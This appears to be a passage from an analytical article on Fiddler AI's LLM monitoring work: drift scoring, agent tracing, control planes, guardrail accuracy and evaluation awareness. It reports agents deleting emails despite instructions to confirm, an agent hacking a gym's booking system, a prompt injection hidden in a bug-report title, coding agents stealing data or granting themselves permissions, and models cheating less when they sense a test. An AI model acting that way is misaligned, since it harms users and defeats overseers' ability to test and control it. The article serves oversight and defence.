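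The gateway figures don't show that hosting open models has become the norm either, though use of these models has grown quickly, as Paka and Gade expected. Gateway users have chosen a tool that makes switching models easy, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns against treating Vercel's traffic as the whole market. More importantly, a company can rent an open-weight model from a provider, as Falconer recommends, and Databricks includes traffic to outside providers in its count.

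If it does, one of the best reasons for monitoring will weaken, because no provider can replace a model that a company runs itself. The company would still have to watch for changes in what its customers ask.

### How Fiddler measures drift

Paka's article of 29 September 2023 was mainly about drift. He gave the example of a chatbot that answered questions about machine-learning software. Its drift score jumped, and a map of the embeddings showed a new group of users asking about deep-learning concepts that the chatbot's designers had not planned for. The company could then add a document on the subject or more training examples.

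Researchers at Fiddler and the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay published the method that December in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023). The software starts with a baseline set of prompts, such as last month's, and converts each prompt to an embedding. An algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, each with a central point. The software records the share of prompts in each group, then assigns every new prompt to the group with the nearest centre and calculates the new shares.

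Comparing the average embedding would be simpler, but Fiddler AI rejected that approach because two very different sets of prompts can have the same average. Gupta and colleagues instead compare the two sets of shares using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *pᵢ* is a group's old share, *qᵢ* its new share and *mᵢ* the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

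The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 bit if the old and new prompts have no groups in common.

An online shop might normally get half its questions about returns and half about deliveries. After Christmas, 80% are about returns and 20% about deliveries. The average of the two mixes is 65% returns and 35% deliveries. Comparing the normal mix with this average gives 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.35), or about 0.068. Comparing the post-Christmas mix with it gives 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.35), or about 0.078. The divergence is the average of these two results, about 0.073 bits.

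Fiddler's current documentation confirms most of this. Fiddler AI's *Detecting Drift in Multi-Dimensional ML and GenAI Model Data* describes the same grouping by k-means and adds that the score accounts for distances between the groups' central points. The general guide to drift, Fiddler AI's *Monitor Model Performance Changes With Fiddler*, uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. The shop's score would be about 0.27 as a distance, so anyone setting an alert needs to know whether the software reports the distance or the divergence.

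Small samples also produce some drift by chance. With *k* groups, *n* new prompts and a large baseline, the average divergence when nothing has changed is roughly (*k* − 1)/(8*n* ln 2) bits. For ten groups and 100 prompts a day, that is about 0.016 bits, or more than a fifth of the shop's post-Christmas score. For 10,000 prompts a day, it is only about 0.00016 bits.

### Why drift does not prove worse answers

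Suppose the shop's chatbot gets 95% of returns questions right and 85% of delivery questions. Its overall accuracy rises from 90% to 93% after Christmas. If the two rates are swapped, accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. The divergence is 0.073 bits in both cases because it is calculated only from the questions.

Answers can also get worse without drift in the questions. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 but forgets to update the chatbot's documents, the chatbot will give customers the wrong deadline, even though the mix of questions may not change. According to Fiddler's documentation, drift can occur without a decline in performance, and grouping can miss subtle changes that do affect performance.

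Paka recommended measuring drift in the answers as well as the prompts. If the questions stay the same but the answers shift, he reasoned, the underlying model has probably changed. This check is useful for a model run by an outside provider because it doesn't require correct answers for comparison. But the size of the shift is not a reliable measure of lost accuracy. An update that makes every answer longer could cause a large shift without making the answers less accurate, while changing "14 days" to "40 days" might barely change an answer's embedding.

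Gupta and colleagues tested only whether the drift score detects a change in the text. They changed the mix of topics or labels in newsgroup posts and online comments, compared food reviews from different years, and measured how strongly the score responded with six types of embedding. The score responded well with most of the newer embeddings, and using more than about ten groups helped little.

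Gupta and colleagues' best evidence of practical value comes from the search bar of an online design platform. The system used 500,000 searches as a baseline and monitored another 1.3 million over two and a half months. In the fifth week the drift score rose and stayed up. Most of the increase came from one group of searches that were either gibberish or in languages other than English. The platform had changed how its software processed such searches that week. The score detected the change and narrowed the search for its cause, but people still had to read the searches and trace the cause themselves. Gupta and colleagues did not report whether the search results got worse.

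## Agents and control while they run, 2025 to 2026

In 2023 and 2024 Paka mostly worried about what LLMs might write, such as invented facts or someone's personal details. From July 2025 he wrote mainly about agents, systems in which an LLM decides which steps to take and which tools to use. An agent that makes a mistake about a refund may send the wrong amount of money, whereas a chatbot would only misinform the customer.

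Paka published Fiddler AI's *A Practical Guide to Monitoring and Controlling Agentic Applications* on 23 July 2025. He borrowed the AI developer Anthropic's distinction between workflows, in which programmers fix the steps in advance, and agents, in which the model directs its own work. He sorted the ways agents fail into five groups.

| Group | Paka's examples |
|---|---|
| Data access and retrieval | Outages, indexing errors, gaps in the data |
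| Prompts and context | Missing or inaccurate background, badly built prompts |
| Model errors | Hallucinations, offensive content |
| Security and privacy | Leaked data, prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) |
| Tools and execution | An agent that can't reach a tool, or lacks the information to use it |

Most of this table would also apply to a chatbot that uses RAG. Only the last group is specific to agents, and both its examples describe an agent failing to act. Paka did not list an example of an agent that has the right tool but does the wrong thing with it.

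The ten measures he recommended have the same limitation, since all of them are ways of scoring text. For safety, he suggested checking for harmful content and jailbreak attempts, toxicity, profanity, emotional tone, banned words and personal data. For quality, he suggested faithfulness (whether an answer sticks to its sources), conciseness, coherence and relevance.

In Paka's five-step procedure, a company sets guardrails, collects detailed logs, and watches a few measures for the whole application, because dozens for every agent would be unmanageable. When an alert goes off, staff trace the fault to a particular agent, conversation or step, then fix it and adjust the guardrails.

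### A refund paid twice

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a customer reports that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy and requests a refund. The payment system sends the money but is slow to confirm it, so the agent requests the refund again. The customer receives $80 and a message about a $40 refund.

The shop's guardrails check for toxicity, personal data and faithfulness. The message passes all three because it is polite, contains no personal data and matches the policy. A limit of one refund per order would have blocked the second payment, but someone at the shop would have had to foresee the need for it.

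The logs are more useful because they contain a trace, a record of the whole run divided into "spans" for the individual steps. According to Fiddler AI's documentation, its software records each tool's inputs, results, timing and errors, so the shop's trace would show two refund requests for one order, the first without a confirmation.

Paka's sample dashboard, for a trading system, showed hallucinations, unsafe inputs, faithfulness and daily cost. A similar dashboard at the shop would look normal and give staff no reason to investigate duplicate refunds. If the agent makes 2,000 refunds a day at $40 each and pays 1% of them twice, the shop loses $800 a day and may not find out until an accountant notices. Once staff chart refunds per order, they can open the affected conversations and find the same delay before every duplicate.

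Paka suggests fixes such as changing the prompt, switching models and improving retrieval, but none of these would reliably correct this fault. Giving each refund a unique number, an ordinary software engineering practice, would work better because the payment system would then ignore repeats. The shop could then add a slow payment system to its tests.

### Human approval and the power to stop

Paka paid more attention to AI systems' actions in Fiddler AI's *Enterprise AI Observability in the Age of Superintelligence*, published on 22 August 2025. He used "superintelligence" to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), although many researchers reserve the word for systems far more capable than people. He wanted companies to judge such a system on its correctness, alignment (whether it follows human values and intent), robustness, reasoning in unfamiliar fields, independent decisions, and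 effects on the world.

Paka proposed passing every external action, such as an email or a payment, through a filter. A person would approve any decision with serious consequences for money or customer safety. An audit trail would record what the system did and on whose instructions, and the company could pause or stop the system "within split seconds".

Some of this was already possible in 2025. A company could log an agent's tool calls and require a person to approve large payments. If checking a refund takes two minutes, though, checking all 2,000 would take about 67 hours of work a day. Checking only the 3% above some limit would take two hours, but the shop would miss the duplicated kettle refund.

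Paka's other ideas were proposals. He cited DeepMind's proposal to train one AI to watch another, and Anthropic's goal of being able, by 2027, to find most problems by inspecting a model's internals. He did not demonstrate a monitor that could recognise a misaligned plan, or a log that would stay complete if a system rewrote itself, and he acknowledged that current techniques would have to "evolve significantly".

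Paka also expected an AGI's reasoning to become "a rich source of truth" for checking its work. In April 2023, he and his co-authors had warned that a model's written reasoning could be faulty and still convince people. He did not explain why this would be less of a problem with a more capable system. He hoped people could ask an AGI what it had done last week and why, and get a reliable answer, but the same article mentions the risk that a system might conceal its aims. A guide to observing agents from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) offers the safer approach of building the summary from the trace instead of the model's own account.

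He gave the example of measuring a therapeutic AGI by whether it improved a patient's mood. A system could score well by flattering patients, so a company would also need to know whether they were getting better.

### OpenClaw

In *OpenClaw and the Observability Gap in Autonomous AI Assistants*, which Fiddler AI published on 23 February 2026, Paka applied his argument to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a user's own computer. It takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and can control a browser, manage files and run commands. Paka admired its design but thought its users could not see enough of what it did.

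This time his warnings included wrong actions, such as tools called with the wrong settings and scheduled tasks that run when they shouldn't. He also described agents that get stuck in a loop with one another, behaviour that differs between messaging apps, costs that nobody can attribute to a task, and drift after a provider updates a model. In his example, a user gets a slow reply on Discord because a browser tool timed out and the agent kept retrying until it had filled its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. That chain of events would not be clear from each component's separate logs.

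Paka asked platforms for guardrails, audit trails, records of normal behaviour for comparison, and traces that link each message to the actions that followed. He cited no incidents, but several reported cases help test his argument.

Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, had told her OpenClaw assistant to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails in bulk anyway, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She could see what the agent was doing, but she needed an approval step it could not skip and a stop button that worked. Her case therefore supports Paka's August article more than his February one.

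Krebs on Security also reported that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, had found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. An outsider could use such a page to read private messages and steal the agent's credentials. The main remedy is to take the page offline. O'Reilly warned that an attacker could send data out through the agent's existing connections in a way that looked like normal traffic, so monitoring might not catch it.

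In another case, an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant. An automated system read the title, and after the attacker exploited several more weaknesses, thousands of computers ended up with OpenClaw installed without their owners' consent. Better tracing in OpenClaw would have done little to help these owners, because they did not know they had it.

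Tracing would have been more useful than a toxicity check in a case from August. Bonk (2026), in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, described an agent that removed someone from a waiting list. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent was trying to move its user up the list and said "sorry about that". A toxicity check would not have flagged that apology. The gym could have used a trace to see which commands the agent had run and which records to restore.

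### How much of the gap remains

Some of the missing data was already becoming available when Paka wrote. According to *OpenClaw Observability*, a guide to a third-party add-on, OpenClaw versions from 2026.2 onwards could export token counts, costs and durations. Users needed the add-on to get connected traces and a span for every tool call. So Paka was right about traces, but he overstated the lack of cost data.

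AAIF reports that by about August 2026, OpenClaw's official plugin could export spans for model calls, tool use and repeated loops. The plugin uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this kind of data. According to OpenClaw's *OpenTelemetry export*, any system that accepts the plugin's format can receive the data without code changes, so users can choose among suppliers.

OpenClaw's *Set up OpenTelemetry export* says users have to install the plugin and switch it on. OpenClaw's documentation also notes that one way of running the agent from the command line exports nothing. The plugin leaves out the text of prompts and tool results unless the user opts in, according to OpenClaw Playbook. That default protects privacy, but it means a trace may show that the agent sent an email without showing what the email said.

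Even a complete trace does not show whether the agent did the right thing. AAIF says a run can finish without an error after the agent has called the wrong tool or used old data. It cites a study of coding agents that classed 10.7% of the successful runs in its sample as lucky, because the agents had retried blindly, undone earlier progress or skipped checks. OpenClaw users who switch on the plugin can now see much of what Paka wanted them to, but they still have to judge whether the agent acted correctly and find a way to stop a bad action.

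### The control plane

Gade and Paka had drawn the same distinction a month before the OpenClaw article. On 27 January 2026, in Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Series C*, they wrote that a company could have "pristine traces" and still leak sensitive data. They also announced $30 million from investors led by RPS Ventures, which brought Fiddler's total funding to $100 million. The money would help develop a "control plane", their term for a central layer that observes AI agents and enforces rules on them.

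Gade and Paka described four kinds of control. Causal control means reconstructing what happened, and policy control means blocking or redirecting an action while the agent is running. Measurement control means checking that automatic evaluations are reliable, and economic control means limiting what agents spend. At the online shop, the trace would provide causal control, and a limit of one refund per order would provide policy control. Gade and Paka also listed retries and partial failures, which caused the duplicate refund, among the problems that agents inherit from other complex software.

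The best argument for policy control is that monitoring may come too late to stop an agent from doing harm. According to Fiddler AI's documentation, a trace takes one to two minutes to appear on the dashboard, and an agent could delete many emails in that time. The company's *AI Control Plane* product page lists features that act sooner, including human approval for high-risk decisions and the removal of personal data from a tool's result before the agent reads it. Both resemble ideas from Paka's August article. The page gives no figures for how often these features work.

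Gade and Paka were less convincing when they called a control plane inevitable. They cited a claim that 95% of generative AI pilots fail, but according to the headline of the article they linked to, the failures happen because companies avoid friction. Pilots can fail for many reasons, and the figure does not show that a control plane would have prevented the failures.

Simpler tools can also give a company some control. AAIF recommends a circuit breaker that pauses or ends a run once it passes a set cost, number of steps or duration. A central layer is more attractive when a company has many agents, because staff can change a rule once and keep all the records together. But a bad rule or a breach can then affect every agent at once.

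### Fiddler's guardrails are fast, but how accurate are they?

Fiddler's guardrails use small, specialised models to detect unsafe content, personal data or unfaithful answers. The customer's application sends prompts and answers to these models for scoring. The customer sets a threshold for each, and the guardrail can block any text whose score crosses it. The models run in the customer's own cloud environment, so the customer doesn't have to send the text to another provider.

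In the OpenClaw article, Paka put the response time at under 100 milliseconds. Fiddler AI's *Enterprise Guardrails Benchmarks Analysis* (2025) made the same claim, but its tables show 105 milliseconds for jailbreaks and 120 for toxicity and faithfulness. Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Guardrails* product page now lists under 80. The models may have become faster. Few people would notice the difference in a single answer, but the delays add up for agents. Checking the input and output of 20 steps one after another, at 100 milliseconds per check, would add four seconds.

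Fiddler also tested accuracy in April 2025 on public datasets that it said were not in its training data. It reported F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe items a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Fiddler | Amazon Bedrock | Azure AI Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Toxicity | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
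| Faithfulness | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Fiddler came first in every row, but it ran the comparison itself, and nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of its detectors. It also used equal numbers of safe and unsafe items. Unsafe responses may be rare in ordinary use, in which case a much larger share of alarms could be false.

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 responses, of which 500 are unsafe. A detector catches 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones.

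| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 97,510 | 97,560 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 2,440 alarms are correct, or about 18%. On a sample of 500 unsafe and 500 safe responses, the same detector would raise 450 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so about 98% would be correct. Reviewing all 2,440 alarms at one minute each would take a person about 41 hours. If the guardrail blocks everything it flags, it blocks 1,990 acceptable responses and still misses 50 unsafe ones.

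An F1 score of 0.94 on a balanced sample could come from a detector that catches 94% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 6% of safe ones. With 500 unsafe items in 100,000, that detector would raise 470 correct alarms and 5,970 false ones, so about 7% of its alarms would be correct. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more unsafe items. A company needs both error rates, measured on traffic like its own, to choose a suitable threshold.

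A test set also needs safe examples. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) points out that a guardrail that blocks everything scores 100% on a set of only dangerous prompts. Counting only false alarms is also misleading, because a guardrail that never blocks anything has none. *Poly-Guard* (2025) measured false alarms on safe prompts about rules for lawyers. For the California rules, the average rate was 11.3% for Amazon Bedrock's guardrail, 63% for Llama Guard 4 and 89.6% for Llama Guard 2. Bedrock's rate for the Florida rules was 5.5%, so a company can't assume that a rate measured on one set of prompts will hold for another.

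There is better evidence on detectors that watch what agents do. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested four on records of coding agents that sometimes broke the limits of their task, for example by stealing data or deleting files. One detector used GPT-4.1-mini to judge each proposed action before the agent carried it out. It caught 95.4% of the runs that went wrong and raised a false alarm on 5.6% of the others. A detector with 847 fixed text patterns caught 86.1% of the runs that went wrong but raised a false alarm on 77.8% of the others.

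Felicia and colleagues then calculated that if 8.1% of runs went wrong, about 60% of the AI judge's alarms would be right, compared with 9% for the fixed patterns. If only 0.5% of runs went wrong, as in the example of the 100,000 responses, about 8% of the AI judge's alarms would be right.

They also found that when the AI judge caught a bad run, 89% of the time it flagged the first harmful step or a step within three of it. The figure for the fixed patterns was 23%, about the same as picking a step at random, because most of their alarms came before anything had gone wrong. The judge's figure was lower for stolen data (78%) and for agents that gave themselves extra permissions (72%). An alarm that comes even a few steps after the first harmful one can be too late, for example if that first step deletes a database.

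These results support using an AI judge rather than a long list of text patterns, at least for coding agents. The test was small, with 108 bad runs and 108 good ones. AI models had written the runs, so real agents may be harder to judge. Gade and Paka listed bias, inconsistency and sensitivity to wording among the known weaknesses of AI judges. Fixed rules are still useful where a company can state exactly what it wants to forbid, such as a second refund for the same order.

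### When a model suspects a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. However, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result, so good results before release may not carry over to real use.

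There is some early evidence that this happens. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice called the findings tentative.

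Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found similar evidence but left the size of the effect unclear. In 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, internal signs suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that Anthropic had hardly estimated how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

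This matters less for tests of knowledge. Detecting a test doesn't give a chatbot information it lacks about a bank's fees, so a wrong answer still reveals the gap. Tests of whether an agent will cheat or exceed its permissions are more vulnerable. A company can make these more realistic by using real customer requests and running them in a copy of its normal system. It can then compare the agent's actions there with traces from real use. If the agent breaks a rule more often with customers than in the test, the company should not rely on the test result.
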